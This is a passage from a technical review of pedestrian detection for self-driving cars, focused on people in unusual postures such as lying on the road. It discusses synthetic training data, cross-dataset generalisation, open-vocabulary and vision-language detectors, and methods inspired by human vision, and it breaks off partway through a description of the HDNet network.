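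To pick out the more plausible scenes, they trained a classifier on the real training photographs and 1,000 renderings. For any image x, it estimates D(x), the probability that x is a photograph. They then rendered 8,000 more images and kept those with the highest values, which they call "adversarial imposters". The method borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images while another learns to tell them from real ones. Training the classifier maximises the following quantity, and choosing the renderings minimises it:

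V = average of ln D(x) over real images + average of ln[1 − D(x)] over chosen renderings

A rendering with a D of 0.05 contributes −0.05 to the second average, and one with a D of 0.9 contributes −2.30. Keeping the more convincing rendering therefore lowers V. Huang and Ramanan found that a single round of the two steps worked well, although the steps can be repeated many times.

They trained the detector, RPN+, in three steps:

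1. Train it on the synthetic images.
2. Continue with the real training photographs and the chosen renderings together.
3. Fine-tune it on the real photographs alone.

The table shows the miss rate on the real test photographs at 0.1 false positives per image, with figures from both the paper and Huang and Ramanan's conference poster.

| Detector | Training images | Miss rate at IoU 0.5 (%) | Miss rate at IoU 0.7 (%) |
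|---|---|---|---|
| RPN+BF | Caltech | 54.5 | 82.8 |
| RPN+ | Caltech | 58.8 | 84.2 |
| RPN+ | Synthetic only | 83.5 | 95.2 |
| RPN+ | Real rare images only | 72.4 | 93.7 |
| RPN+ | Synthetic, then real | 48.5 | 77.1 |
| RPN+ | Synthetic, then real with chosen renderings | 46.0 | 74.9 |
| RPN+ | All three steps | 42.5 | 73.7 |

Neither training on the renderings alone nor training on the rare photographs alone was enough. Training on one and then the other cut the miss rate by 24 points compared with the photographs alone, and using the chosen renderings and final fine-tuning cut it by another 6. The paper's text says the full method cut the miss rate by 24% compared with the photographs alone, but its table shows a cut of 30 points. Farley, Zand and Greenspan (2023) also cite a 24% reduction in *Diffusion Dataset Generation*.

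The table doesn't include a detector trained on Caltech and then fine-tuned on the rare photographs, which a developer would need for comparison. Without it, the 24-point difference could come from the unusual poses in the renderings or from training on many more people of any kind. The classifier scored whole images, shrunk to 384 by 288 pixels, so it may have selected for realistic light and backgrounds more than for realistic bodies. Still, the final detector improved when Huang and Ramanan used a better-trained classifier, which suggests that the selection helped in some way.

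The detectors ranked in the same order on synthetic images as on real ones, so synthetic images could be useful for testing detectors on postures that are too dangerous to film. But the ranking was easy to reproduce because the detectors differed so widely, from obsolete designs that missed about 95% of people to one that missed 42%. The best detector had also been trained on images from the renderer used for the synthetic test, which would favour it there.

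### Fallen people pasted into road scenes

*Fallen person detection for autonomous driving* (2023) provides more direct evidence about people on the ground. The researchers used 218 photographs of fallen people, with masks marking which pixels belonged to the body, and pasted the bodies into 1,820 real road images. Another program then made each body and its new background look more alike, and a last step removed artefacts along the body's edge.

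After training a detector this way, the team tested it on real photographs of fallen people on roads, 1,400 from the K-City test site and 1,161 from Yonsei University. Average precision was 0.815 at K-City, 0.287 higher than the baseline, and 0.753 at Yonsei, 0.210 higher.

If the baseline detector was trained on ordinary street images, the gains came mostly from the added bodies, but if it was trained on crude paste-ups, they came from the blending. Blending could well matter, because crude pasting often looks wrong. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of animals pasted into road scenes in which some animals were incomplete and their size varied, often with unrealistic results.

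The 218 bodies and 1,820 roads allow almost 400,000 combinations, but these contain only 218 views of a body, and a detector could memorise many of them. Testing on real images partly guards against this, because memorising the training bodies would not help much with other people. However, the test sets consist of images of fallen people, so the scores are little guide to how often the detector would mistake a bag or a dark patch on an empty road for a casualty.

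### Generated people in chosen poses

Pasted photographs can show only the postures that somebody has already photographed. In *Artificial Dummies for Urban Dataset Augmentation*, Vobecký, Hurych and colleagues (2020) built DummyNet, a generator that draws a new person into a real street scene. Its inputs are the positions of the joints, a picture that sets the person's clothes and hair, and the background. The team trained it on about 769,000 video frames of people. Another program supplies the joint positions by sampling from groups of similar poses.

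The table shows log-average miss rates with and without the generated people. In the night test, the detector had labelled training images only from daytime, plus night scenes without people.

| Detector and test | Without generated people (%) | With generated people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CSP, CityPersons, standard test | 11.4 | 10.3 |
| CSP, CityPersons, partly hidden people | 10.7 | 9.1 |
| CSP, Caltech, standard test | 3.8 | 3.5 |
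| Faster R-CNN, night scenes | 41.9 | 25.0 |

The improvement is by far the largest at night, but control over pose can explain only part of it. Simply pasting cut-out people into the training scenes lowered the miss rate to 30.7%, about two thirds of the full gain. Most of the benefit probably came from training on any people at all against dark backgrounds.

None of these tests measures unusual poses separately. The team also used rules to place new people on the ground at plausible locations, basing their size and position on people already in the scene. This suits pedestrians on pavements better than casualties in a traffic lane. Even if the team had generated people lying across the road, CSP would have gained little from them because it uses fixed upright boxes.

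Adding more generated people did not always help. Vobecký and colleagues trained a very small classifier on 100 real pictures of people, plus varying numbers of generated ones, and set it to raise false alarms on 10% of pictures without people. It missed 68.2% of people when trained with no generated pictures, 42.5% with 75, 63.6% with 500 and 46.3% with 1,000. The researchers suspect that performance sometimes fell because generated people differ from real ones, although results this irregular may also be partly due to chance.

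The mix of poses may matter as well as the number of pictures. In *Data Augmentation for Pedestrians in Corner Case* (2023), Nie, Chen and colleagues group pedestrians by the confidence a pose-estimation program assigns to them and adjust the share of each group in the training data. They report significantly better detection. Low confidence can indicate an unusual pose, but also a person who is small or partly hidden, so this method may increase the share of all three.

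Farley and colleagues describe another method that generates figures in different poses and embeds them in scenes from a real dataset, which yields many more examples of rare poses. SynPoses, a synthetic dataset of pedestrians in unusual poses, appears to take a similar approach. There seems to be no independent test of SynPoses on real photographs of such poses, and having more training images does not by itself show that a detector misses fewer pedestrians.

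### Simulated pedestrians made to look filmed

Recent work combines a simulator, which provides each body's exact pose, with a generator that makes the result look like real video. *BodyBridge* (Azer and Flohr, 2026) starts with the driving simulator CARLA. Other generators often receive only the distance to each part of the scene or a box around each person, which leaves some of the posture unspecified, including which way the person faces. BodyBridge adds a map that links every visible pixel of a person to a place on a standard human body. For people within 15 metres, it placed 81.2% of joints in roughly the right position, compared with 66.6% for a generator that received only distances.

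Azer and Flohr then checked whether such images improve a detector. They added about 900 generated frames to the training images from KITTI, a set of real driving scenes, and repeated this with nine versions of the frames. The versions had the same scenes and bounding boxes and differed only in the generated pixels. They trained a small YOLO11 detector six times with each version.

Versions of the generated frames that preserved people's poses better generally produced better detectors, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But even with the most faithful version, average precision was about the same as without generated frames, and less faithful versions lowered it by 0.010 to 0.039. KITTI mostly shows ordinary pedestrians, so this test can't rule out a benefit for unusual poses. It does show that adding realistic frames with known labels doesn't always improve a detector.

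Wrong labels may explain some of the losses. The bounding boxes come from the simulator, so if the generator moves a limb or leaves out a distant person, the box no longer fits the picture. Making people look more realistic can worsen this problem. When the team replaced all of the generator's simulated training video with real video, using poses estimated by a program, people looked more realistic, but the share of joints in roughly the right position fell from 80.5% to 68.8%.

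Another simulator project, *ARCANE-PedSynth* by Riaz, Wielgosz and López Peña (2026), focuses on how people cross the road. Only 9% of CARLA's own pedestrians cross. *ARCANE-PedSynth* can raise that share to 75%, and its pedestrians can hesitate, run, stop halfway or turn back. A model trained and tested on simulated streets to predict who will cross scored 89 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall, but this is not evidence of better performance on real streets.

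### What simulated data leaves out

The ARCANE-PedSynth program has 12 behaviours and five character types, such as "business person" and "parent with child", but no pedestrian falls or lies on the road. Adding a fallen character would not be enough, because the program labels a person less than 50 metres away only if their bounding box is at least 15 pixels wide and 30 high. With its camera, the box around somebody lying across the road would be too short at more than about ten metres, so the person would go unlabelled and count as background in training.

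Other collections are also limited. According to *Diversifying Human Pose in Synthetic Data for Aerial-view Human Detection* (2024), an earlier synthetic dataset for drones contained only people who were standing, squatting or lying face down. *CrowdSim2* (2023) mentions a dataset of fallen people rendered in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, but warns that commercial games restrict researchers who need new behaviours. The body model behind BodyBridge doesn't fully represent children, unusual body shapes, clothing, carried objects or mobility aids. Separate work can fill some of these gaps. *WheelPose* (2024) rendered datasets of wheelchair users, each with 70,000 frames, although these were made for programs that locate joints, not for pedestrian detectors.

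Training data should also include objects that resemble people. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) used simulated copies of real places to train a lidar detector. When the team tested it on real data, two thirds of its confident pedestrian boxes were on objects such as bollards, bins, shrubs and parked bikes, which the simulated places lacked. The team then added eight kinds of street clutter to the simulations. A camera detector trained on people lying down, but never on blankets, rubbish bags or torn tyres, could similarly mistake those objects for people.

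Rendered people also differ from filmed ones in texture, light and sharpness. *Adversarial Appearance Learning in Augmented Cityscapes for Pedestrian Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes earlier synthetic data as very useful but still distinguishable from real images. More data can make up for some of this difference. *ParGANDA* (2023) describes a game-engine dataset with over 40 million labelled pedestrians, compared with about a million in the largest real datasets it lists. It reports that training only on synthetic people gave results comparable to training on real ones, but that performance still dropped on real test images.

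Differences between rendered and photographed images could be especially harmful if only the unusual people are synthetic. If every standing person in the training data is photographed and every person lying down is rendered, the detector could learn to recognise people lying down by their unnaturally clean edges, which real casualties don't have. Developers can reduce this risk by also rendering standing people and harmless objects in the same way, so that clean edges no longer indicate a person on the ground.

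*Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) reviews 110 studies that find or create rare driving situations. The limitations these studies discuss include the gap between simulated and real data, unrealistic scenes and doubts about whether results generalise. Testing the safety of automated vehicles was a goal of 73% of the studies. Testing a system on a simulated scene can reveal a weakness even if training on that scene would not fix it.

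### The cost for ordinary pedestrians

Training on rare postures in place of ordinary ones can make a detector worse at finding people who are standing or walking. Huang and Ramanan's final detector, which was not trained on any Caltech images, did poorly on the ordinary Caltech test. They suspect that people's sizes and proportions differ too much between the two datasets. The result does not show what happens when rare images are added to ordinary ones.

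Adding generated people to ordinary training images had mixed results. DummyNet slightly improved the detection of ordinary pedestrians, whereas BodyBridge's frames made little difference or did some harm. Neither study directly reports the trade-off between detecting ordinary and unusual people, which would require miss rates for each group before and after adding the generated people, at the same false-alarm rate.

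Even a small loss on ordinary pedestrians can outweigh a large gain in the total count, because there are so many more of them. Suppose that the miss rate for unusual postures falls by g percentage points and the rate for everyone else rises by l points. The detector misses more people in total if the share of people in unusual postures is below

Break-even share = l ÷ (g + l)

If adding rare postures to the training data raises the detection rate by 25 percentage points for people in unusual postures and lowers it by 1 point for everyone else, the detector misses fewer people overall only when more than about 3.8% of them are in unusual postures. If the share is 1%, then for every 1,000 people the detector misses 2.5 fewer in unusual postures but 9.9 more of the others. It might still be safer if the additional misses are distant people on pavements and the people it now finds are lying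 in the car's path.

### Whether the gain carries over to other postures

Developers can't add every posture, so it matters whether training on some of them helps with the rest. None of the studies above seems to have tested this by leaving a posture out of the training data and measuring how often the detector misses people in that posture. Huang and Ramanan took their training and test photographs from the same searches, and the fallen-person detector was trained and tested on people on the ground. Both results show that a detector can recognise new people in the kinds of situation it was trained on.

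*A-Eye* (2022) separated the effect of rare examples from the effect of more examples by comparing three sets of training data: one with the natural mix of scenes, one with more pedestrians, and one that included rare, safety-critical situations. The model trained with the rare situations recognised pedestrians best in 21 newly generated cases. However, these test cases were few, and they showed rare traffic situations of the same general kind as those added in training, not new postures.

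Training on some unusual postures may help a detector recognise others. A detector that learns to stretch its boxes around people lying down could do the same for people crawling, and one that has seen many bodies from unusual angles may rely less on finding two vertical legs below a torso. But the gain could be narrow. When AlexNet was trained on rotated objects, it improved little on new ones. The orchard detector trained on oranges also did badly on unusual poses, even though its training images included some.

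An experiment could measure carry-over by training three versions of one detector. One would learn only from ordinary pedestrians, another would also learn from several unusual postures, and the last would learn from those postures plus the one under test. At the same false-alarm rate,

Carry-over = fall in miss rate from adding the other postures ÷ fall in miss rate from adding the tested posture as well

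In an invented example, a detector trained on ordinary pedestrians misses 50% of crouching people. Adding images of people lying down and falling to the training data lowers this to 42%, and adding images of crouching people as well lowers it to 20%. The carry-over from the other postures is therefore 8 of the 30 percentage points, or 27%, so developers would still need examples of crouching. Both expanded training sets should have the same number of added images, or the last detector could do better simply because it had more training data.

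One such experiment could use the two existing fallen-person test sets. A team could add only crouching and kneeling people to the training data, then measure how often the detector finds people lying on the road.

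## Broader training data and large pretrained models

Developers can add unusual postures to the training data one at a time, or they can train on pictures of people varied enough that they probably already include many unusual postures. Web photographs show people asleep on beaches, slumped on sofas and dressed for carnivals, scenes that street cameras seldom record. Broader training has clearly helped detectors cope with new cities and cameras, but there is much less evidence that it helps them find people in unusual poses.

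### From one road dataset to another

Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection*, trained detectors on one road dataset and tested them on another. The table shows log-average miss rates on the standard test. "Adapted" Faster R-CNN includes the changes that the CityPersons team made for pedestrians, while "plain" Faster R-CNN uses the same feature network without those changes. ALFNet, CSP and BGCNet are also designed for pedestrians, and Cascade R-CNN is a general object detector.

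| Detector | Caltech, trained on Caltech (%) | Caltech, trained on CityPersons (%) | CityPersons, trained on CityPersons (%) | CityPersons, trained on Caltech (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Faster R-CNN | 8.7 | 21.1 | 15.4 | 46.9 |
| Plain Faster R-CNN | 12.2 | 17.6 | 24.1 | 52.4 |
| ALFNet | 6.1 | 17.8 | 12.0 | 47.3 |
| CSP | 5.0 | 12.1 | 11.0 | 43.7 |
| BGCNet | 4.1 | 10.2 | 8.8 | 41.4 |
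| Cascade R-CNN | 6.2 | 8.8 | 11.2 | 36.5 |

When the specialist detectors were trained on CityPersons instead of Caltech, their miss rates on Caltech more than doubled. Cascade R-CNN's rose by about 40%, which moved it from worse than most of the specialists to better than all of them. Every detector trained on Caltech did badly on CityPersons. The team blames the lack of variety in Caltech, whose nearly 43,000 training images contain only 1,273 different people.

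Hasan and colleagues argue that specialist detectors do poorly on other datasets because their designers fitted anchor settings, box proportions and other details to particular benchmarks. The two versions of Faster R-CNN partly support this. When both were trained on CityPersons, the adapted version did much better than the other on CityPersons but worse on Caltech. When both were trained on Caltech, the adapted version still did better on CityPersons, perhaps because the changes suit CityPersons images whatever the training data. BGCNet and Cascade R-CNN both use the HRNet feature network, so a stronger feature network can't explain the difference between them.

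The team's follow-up, *Pedestrian Detection: Domain Generalization, CNNs, Transformers and Beyond* (2022), suggests another reason. Cascade R-CNN extracts features again from inside each candidate box, so the features line up with the person even in unfamiliar images. CSP has no such step, and in new cities it often missed people who were small, dimly lit or partly hidden. This explanation is plausible, but the detectors also differ in other ways.

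Fixed box proportions may also have hurt CSP. When trained on EuroCity Persons, it had a miss rate of 11.5% on CityPersons but 19.4% on EuroCity Persons itself, where Cascade R-CNN had 6.9%. CSP's fixed proportions match the boxes in CityPersons but not the tight boxes in EuroCity Persons. A tight box around somebody standing side-on might be only 0.2 times as wide as it is high. Even if CSP predicted that person's height and position exactly, its box would be about twice as wide, giving an IoU of 0.49, and the person would count as missed.

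### What web images added

The team also trained detectors on CrowdHuman, a set of 15,000 web images with about 23 people in each, and on Wider Pedestrian, a set of 90,000 street and surveillance images. After training only on CrowdHuman, Cascade R-CNN had a miss rate of 3.4% on Caltech, about half its rate after training on Caltech itself. Its miss rate on the more demanding CityPersons was 15.1%, which was worse than after training on CityPersons.

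Varied images helped most when the detector trained on them before training on road images. Training on EuroCity Persons alone gave a miss rate of 10.9% on CityPersons, and training on Wider Pedestrian first lowered this to 9.7%. Mixing both web-style datasets with EuroCity Persons in a single round of training gave 10.9%, the same as EuroCity Persons alone. On Caltech, pretraining on Wider Pedestrian lowered the miss rate from 8.1% to 2.5%, compared with a human baseline of 0.88%.

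A newer feature network did not always benefit more from the extra data. The follow-up compared HRNet, a convolutional network, with the newer Swin Transformer, using Cascade R-CNN for both. Swin did better when trained on CityPersons and tested on EuroCity Persons (14.8% against 17.4%), but much worse when trained on CrowdHuman and tested on Caltech (10.1% against 3.4%). The team concluded that convolutional networks tolerate large differences between training and test images better than transformers do. However, Swin won one of the six comparisons in which detectors were trained only on web-style images, and the team acknowledged that developers had had less time to tune transformers. The result is several years old and is weak evidence about current transformers.

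### Why a new city differs from a new posture

Training a detector on images from many cities may do little to help it detect someone lying down. Moving a detector from Los Angeles to Hamburg changes the camera, light and buildings, but people still mostly walk upright, with their heads at the top of a tall, narrow box, so what it has learned about body shape still applies. When someone lies down on a familiar street, that shape changes even though the setting is the same.

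Cross-dataset scores would hardly reveal poor detection of unusual poses, because rare postures barely affect an overall miss rate, and CityPersons and EuroCity Persons exclude people who are sitting or lying down from scoring. The near-human score on Caltech has the same limitation. Hasan and colleagues expect crowded web images to contain more varied poses, which seems right, but their tests can't show whether those poses contributed to the improvement.

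### Finding people from a text prompt

An open-vocabulary detector has no fixed list of categories, so a user can type "person lying on the road" without retraining it. The idea builds on CLIP, a network that, as *ALOOD* (2026) explains, learned from large numbers of images paired with text. CLIP turns a picture and a caption into two lists of numbers, or vectors, and training makes the vectors similar when the two belong together. A simple open-vocabulary detector does the same for each candidate region of the image:

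Similarity = (v · t) ÷ (|v| × |t|)

Here v is the region's vector and t is the prompt's. Their similarity is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The detector converts this similarity into a confidence score. Adding words to the prompt helps only if training has linked those words to the right kind of region.

Detectors that take text prompts differ in when they combine the text with the image, which affects their speed. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) lists Grounding DINO, which combines the two at several layers, at 3.2 frames a second. It lists YOLO-World, which processes the text in advance and builds the result into its weights, at 52.1. A car at 50 km/h travels 4.3 metres per frame with Grounding DINO and 27 centimetres with YOLO-World, although these speeds may differ on a car's computer. *OV-DEIM* (2026) reports a detector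 that is faster than YOLO-World and beats it on COCO by 0.5 to 3.4 points of average precision, depending on model size. Speed alone therefore doesn't rule out text prompts in cars.

Vision-language models can also find people. Some answer questions such as "Is anyone lying on the road?", and others output the coordinates of a bounding box as text. These boxes usually lack confidence scores, which makes it hard to set the model to a chosen false-alarm rate.

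The main reason to hope that such systems cope with people who look unusual is the amount of training data. According to *OVEarth-Bench* (2026), the second version of YOLO-World learned from about 1.62 million images with 14.7 million labelled regions, and a newer model, LocateAnything, learned from 12 million images with 785 million boxes. Even COCO, a much smaller collection, has 262,465 labelled people in its training images, according to *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026). If 1% of them were lying down, COCO would have about 2,600 people in that posture, nearly four times as many as CityPersons has in all unusual postures combined.

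However, many of those people would be on beds, sofas and beaches, and few on asphalt in front of a car. A program labelled 246,000 of YOLO-World's training images, and it may have overlooked people in unusual poses, leaving them unlabelled, much as automatic filters discarded kneeling workers in the study by Agarwal and colleagues.

### Tests of current systems

Nobody seems to have published a test of how often open-vocabulary detectors or vision-language models find real people who are crouching, lying down or in costume on a street. The closest evidence comes from the rendered construction scenes, where the change to workers' poses lowered the detection rate of OWLv2, prompted with "person" and "worker", almost as much as that of YOLO11s. The two detectors differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of broad training, but OWLv2's detection rate clearly still depended on posture despite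 that training.

There are claims that large pretrained models detect wheelchair users, but no detection rates. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) write in *From Camera-Based Sensing to Reasoning* that Grounding DINO successfully identifies them, but don't say how often. The Montreal tests of mobility aids don't provide a rate for such models, because Liu and colleagues trained all seven detectors on their own categories and none takes text prompts. Their images are public, so somebody could run Grounding DINO or YOLO-World on them with the prompt "person" and count the misses.

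There is more evidence on rare road events. In *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving*, Manalu, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models that accept video and text, using 1,709 dashcam clips, about half of which show a collision. Each model received 16 frames per clip and several differently worded questions. Another language model then compared each answer with a description that people had checked, to assess whether the event, its cause and its participants matched. On a sample of answers, its assessments agreed almost perfectly with those of human judges.

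| Model | Said there was a hazard (%) | Explained it correctly (%) | Mentioned it correctly when asked only to describe the clip (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.8 | 46.5 | 31.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 94.9 | 39.6 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-VL (235 billion parameters) | 72.0 | 25.9 | 16.8 |

The scores for saying there was a hazard are weak evidence that the models can recognise one, because every clip contains a hazard. A model that always answered "yes" would score 100%, and the test gives no false-alarm rate. In their explanations, models overlooked the hazard, described collisions as near misses or mentioned vehicles that were not there. Seven models fine-tuned on driving data did worse than the best general models, averaging at most 10% across the questions.

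The wording of the question mattered greatly. GPT-5 was right 20% of the time when asked what was unusual and 37% when asked what was dangerous. A lack of frames showing the hazard doesn't seem to be the main problem. In the 823 clips where the hazard lasted less than half the clip, taking all 16 frames from the hazard raised GPT-5's average only from 34.4% to 38.2%.

These scores don't measure how often the models detect people, because many clips show only vehicles, and a model can see a pedestrian clearly but get the cause of the accident wrong. Only three clips show a pedestrian falling, so even a model that recognised all three could have a true miss rate as high as 63%, by the 95% limit used earlier for perfect results. The version of GPT-5 tested dates from August 2025, and newer models may do better. The largest open models ran on four data-centre processors, which is hardly practical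 in a car.

Performance on other rare street scenes is also uneven. *Urban Risk-Aware Navigation via VQA-Based Event Maps for People with Low Vision* (2026) tested a model that answers questions about street photographs. The model did best on vehicles and pedestrians but recognised only 17% of construction zones and 24% of surface hazards. Its answers about stairs were correct 95% of the time, largely because it usually reported no stairs.

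### False alarms and the fit of the boxes

A detector that responds to almost any prompt may also respond when nothing matches. In the ORIC test of unexpected objects, Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro wrongly reported 45% of the objects that were plausible but absent. Sample images in *OOVDet* (2026) show a comparison detector confidently giving names from its list to objects that were not on it. If "person" is the only prompt, a detector might label a roll of carpet on the road as a person. Adding prompts such as "carpet" and "rubbish bag" could help by giving it a better match, though this needs testing on roads.

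Indoor fall detection raises similar concerns. *From zero-target transfer to target-site personalization* (2026) points out that a model can separate falls from other activities reasonably well and still raise many false alarms at the chosen threshold. The model may also report a new fall when somebody is already on the floor. This second error matters less on a road, because a car would need to brake whether the person was falling or already on the ground.

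Most evidence on how well these models place boxes comes from familiar objects. *Towards General Urban Monitoring with Vision-Language Models* (2025), a review of 32 papers, found that systems using Grounding DINO and similar models placed boxes well around common kinds of object. Changes in appearance make the task harder. *LLMDet* (2025) reports results for six such changes, including average precision for Grounding DINO of 44.8% in bad weather, 40.2% on cartoons and 29.8% on tattoos. A cartoon figure may be standing normally, so these results are a better guide to unusual textures than to unusual postures.

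### Generalisation or hidden coverage

If a large pretrained detector found most people lying on the road, it might have learned enough about bodies to recognise a posture absent from its training data, or that data might have included thousands of people lying down. The same uncertainty applies to Gemini's near-perfect score on rotated objects and to the very large networks that performed well on unusual views.

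A system commonly labelled "zero-shot" may have seen examples of a category in training, even though the label suggests it had none. As *Fine-Grained Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Fined-Grained Prompts* (2025) explains, open-vocabulary training supplements labelled boxes with captioned images. A category can be missing from the boxes and still appear in thousands of captions. If "person lying down" appears in the captions this way, it is at most under-represented in the training data, not out of distribution.

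Even if a detector finds people lying on the road, we need to know which explanation is right to predict whether it will find people in other unusual postures. If success depends on coverage, a detector may fail without warning on anything its training data lacked, and developers who use somebody else's model often don't know what those data contained. The weak results on construction zones fit the coverage explanation, and the study suggests that training data favoured pedestrians and vehicles. But construction zones also vary more in appearance, so they may simply be harder to recognise.

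Training data taken from the web may include some of the test pictures and clips. Huang and Ramanan collected their pictures of pedestrians in danger through Google and Baidu, and some of the dashcam clips come from social media. Testing on newly taken photographs would rule out memorised pictures, but the postures could still resemble ones in the training data.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to remove a posture from the training data and retrain. They would need three versions of one detector: one trained only on ordinary road images, one on a broad collection without anybody lying down, and one on the same collection without an equal number of randomly chosen upright people. At the same false-alarm rate, on new photographs of people lying on roads,

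Share of the gain due to coverage = (miss rate without lying people − miss rate with them) ÷ (miss rate of the road-only detector − miss rate with them)

In an invented example, a detector trained only on road images misses 60% of people lying down, while one trained on broader data misses 10%. Without images of people lying down in its training data, the broader detector misses 40%. Coverage of that pose therefore accounts for 30 of the 50 percentage points gained, and generalisation accounts for the other 20.

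The removal would have to be thorough, with people checking a sample of the remaining images, because programs that estimate posture are least reliable on unusual bodies. Captions that mention people lying down would have to be removed too. YOLO-World's text encoder comes from CLIP, which has already learned from captioned pictures, so a strict test would also require retraining the encoder. All this would be expensive but possible with 1.62 million images, and much harder with LocateAnything's 12 million.

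Outsiders can't retrain a closed model, but they can test it on something that did not exist when its training ended. For clothing, they could use a costume made after that date with an outline unlike earlier ones. Postures are harder to test this way, because people have already been photographed in most of the positions a body can take.

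## Methods drawn from research on human vision

Developers can change how a detector learns or computes instead of adding more training pictures, and researchers have proposed several such changes based on how people see. People take longer over difficult pictures, rely on overall shape, learn from many views of the same objects and can recognise a body by its movement. Most experiments on these proposals test whether a network can classify an object whose position is already given, so they provide little direct evidence of how often a detector would miss somebody lying in the road.

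### Longer processing for difficult images

People recognise rotated objects more often when they see them for 150 milliseconds instead of 40. Ollikka and colleagues cite evidence that signals travel mainly forwards through the visual system for about the first 80 milliseconds, after which later areas also send signals back to earlier ones. This feedback seems to help the brain group an object's parts and fill in hidden ones, which would be useful for recognising a body partly covered by grass.

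Recurrent networks imitate this feedback by running the same layers several times, each time using the previous result:

State after step t = f(image, state after step t − 1)

An adaptive-time version stops processing a region when its confidence reaches a set level. If 95% of the regions in a street image need one step and the other 5% need eight, the average is 1.35 steps, so this part of the computation is only about a third larger than if every region took one step.

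The stopping rule could be a weakness, because the network stops after the first step if it confidently scores a person lying down as background. A better rule might be to continue when a detector's internal scores disagree, which Miller and colleagues suggested as a warning of missed objects.

Ollikka and colleagues list eight studies of recurrent vision models from 2012 to 2023, but they knew of none that tested such a model on unusual poses. The argument for recurrence therefore rests on the time people need to recognise objects in these poses, which has other possible explanations. VGGT, a model without feedback connections, also matched people at comparing objects seen from different sides.

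### Turning the object upright again

People may recognise an unfamiliar view by mentally rotating it until it matches a familiar one. Dinh and Deny (2026), in *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, built a small network that works in a similar way. An encoder, f, turns a picture x into 70 numbers. An operator, φ, changes those numbers to imitate a rotation of 36 degrees. If a training picture has been turned by k such steps, the network reverses them:

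Z = φ^−k f(x)

Training penalises wrong labels predicted from Z, and it also penalises any distance between the values of Z for two rotated copies of the same picture. The rotation isn't given at test time, so the network tries each possible rotation and chooses the one whose results best match stored examples.

Dinh and Deny trained the network on handwritten digits rotated by up to 72 degrees in either direction, then tested it on the full range of rotations. A comparable network without the operator became much less accurate beyond 72 degrees. With the operator, accuracy stayed almost level, because the network can repeat a learned step as many times as necessary. Training included none of the larger rotations, so this is clear evidence of generalisation, but only for digits on checkerboard backgrounds. They acknowledge that nobody has shown such methods to work out of distribution on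 large, complex datasets.

A rotation operator might help detect a pedestrian who is lying straight but not one who is crouching, because crouching moves the limbs relative to one another. Developers would also need operators for these limb movements, and training images in which the amount of movement is known. A program that renders people could supply those images.

A simpler method is to rotate the whole street image by 90 degrees and run an ordinary detector on it again. The box around a person lying across the road becomes tall and narrow, which suits upright anchors. The second run roughly doubles the computation, and the rotation also turns the road on its side. Abbas and Deny found that the weaker networks in their tests became less accurate when they rotated only the background. Kerbs and barriers would also become vertical, and the detector might mistake some of them for people.

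### Shape rather than texture

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) used pictures that combined one object's shape with another's surface, such as a cat with elephant skin. People usually named the shape, while standard networks more often named the texture. The team then repainted ImageNet photographs in the styles of various paintings, which made texture a poor guide to the correct label. Networks trained on the repainted photographs relied more on shape and were more robust to many image distortions. Using these photographs in training also improved general object detection.

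By 2021, Geirhos and colleagues had found that very large networks were closing the gap with people on 17 kinds of distortion. Most of these, such as blur and changed colours, don't change how an object's parts are arranged, but Ollikka and colleagues point out that rotation changes the overall structure of the picture. A network's success with unfamiliar textures is therefore weak evidence that it can recognise people in unfamiliar postures.

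*Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) describes another approach, the "neural harmonizer", which Fel and colleagues proposed in 2022. It trains a network to label images correctly while relying on the features that people consider important.

Relying more on shape could help a detector find someone in a patterned costume with an ordinary outline. It could also make the detector worse at finding people who are lying down or carrying umbrellas, if it has mostly learned the shapes of upright pedestrians carrying nothing. Tests of such a detector should therefore report results for clothing and posture separately.

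### Many views of the same objects

Children see the same rooms and objects from many positions and in changing light, while a typical web photograph shows one view of a scene. Two studies led by Spandan Madan tested whether more varied views help networks. In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) trained networks to name both an object and the direction it was seen from. A network might be shown one car model only from the front and another only from the side, then have to recognise the first model from the side.

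The team varied the number of object and viewpoint combinations in the training data but kept the number of images the same. With more combinations, the networks became much better at unseen combinations and somewhat worse at familiar ones. Using separate networks for the object and the viewpoint worked much better on unseen combinations than using one network for both. Doubling the width of the shared network did not produce the same gain, so the separate networks' larger total size doesn't explain their advantage.

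For pedestrian data, this suggests photographing each posture in many outfits, places and lighting conditions, even if that means fewer pictures of each combination. A detector trained on people lying down by day and people standing by day and night might then detect somebody lying down at night. But every object and viewpoint in the study appeared somewhere in training, so the result doesn't show that a network can recognise an entirely new posture. The team tested vehicles and digits, and left objects that change shape, as bodies do, for future work.

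*Improving generalization by mimicking the human visual diet* (Madan, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of variety in training images, using more realistic scenes. The researchers rendered copies of 1,288 real rooms with different lighting, materials and viewpoints. For each kind of change, they made five groups of images and kept one for testing. The table shows how often ResNet, a standard network, named objects correctly after training on the same number of images from either one group or four.

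| What was new in the test images | Trained on one group (%) | Trained on four groups (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 85 | 94 |
| Materials | 64 | 89 |
| Viewpoint | 63 | 73 |

Viewpoint remained the hardest of the three changes. One kind of variety was a poor substitute for another, and using the wrong kind usually lowered performance by at least 10%. More varied lighting in street images is therefore unlikely to make up for a lack of varied postures.

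### How HDNet learns from varied views

The same team built the Human Diet Network (HDNet), which has the strongest results among these methods on unfamiliar views in realistic scenes. It extends CRTNet, the network that combines an object with its surroundings, and works as follows:

1. HDNet receives an image and the correct box around one object. It makes a close-up of the object and a copy of the whole image, both 224 pixels square.
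2. One part of the network predicts a label from the close-up and estimates how confident it is.
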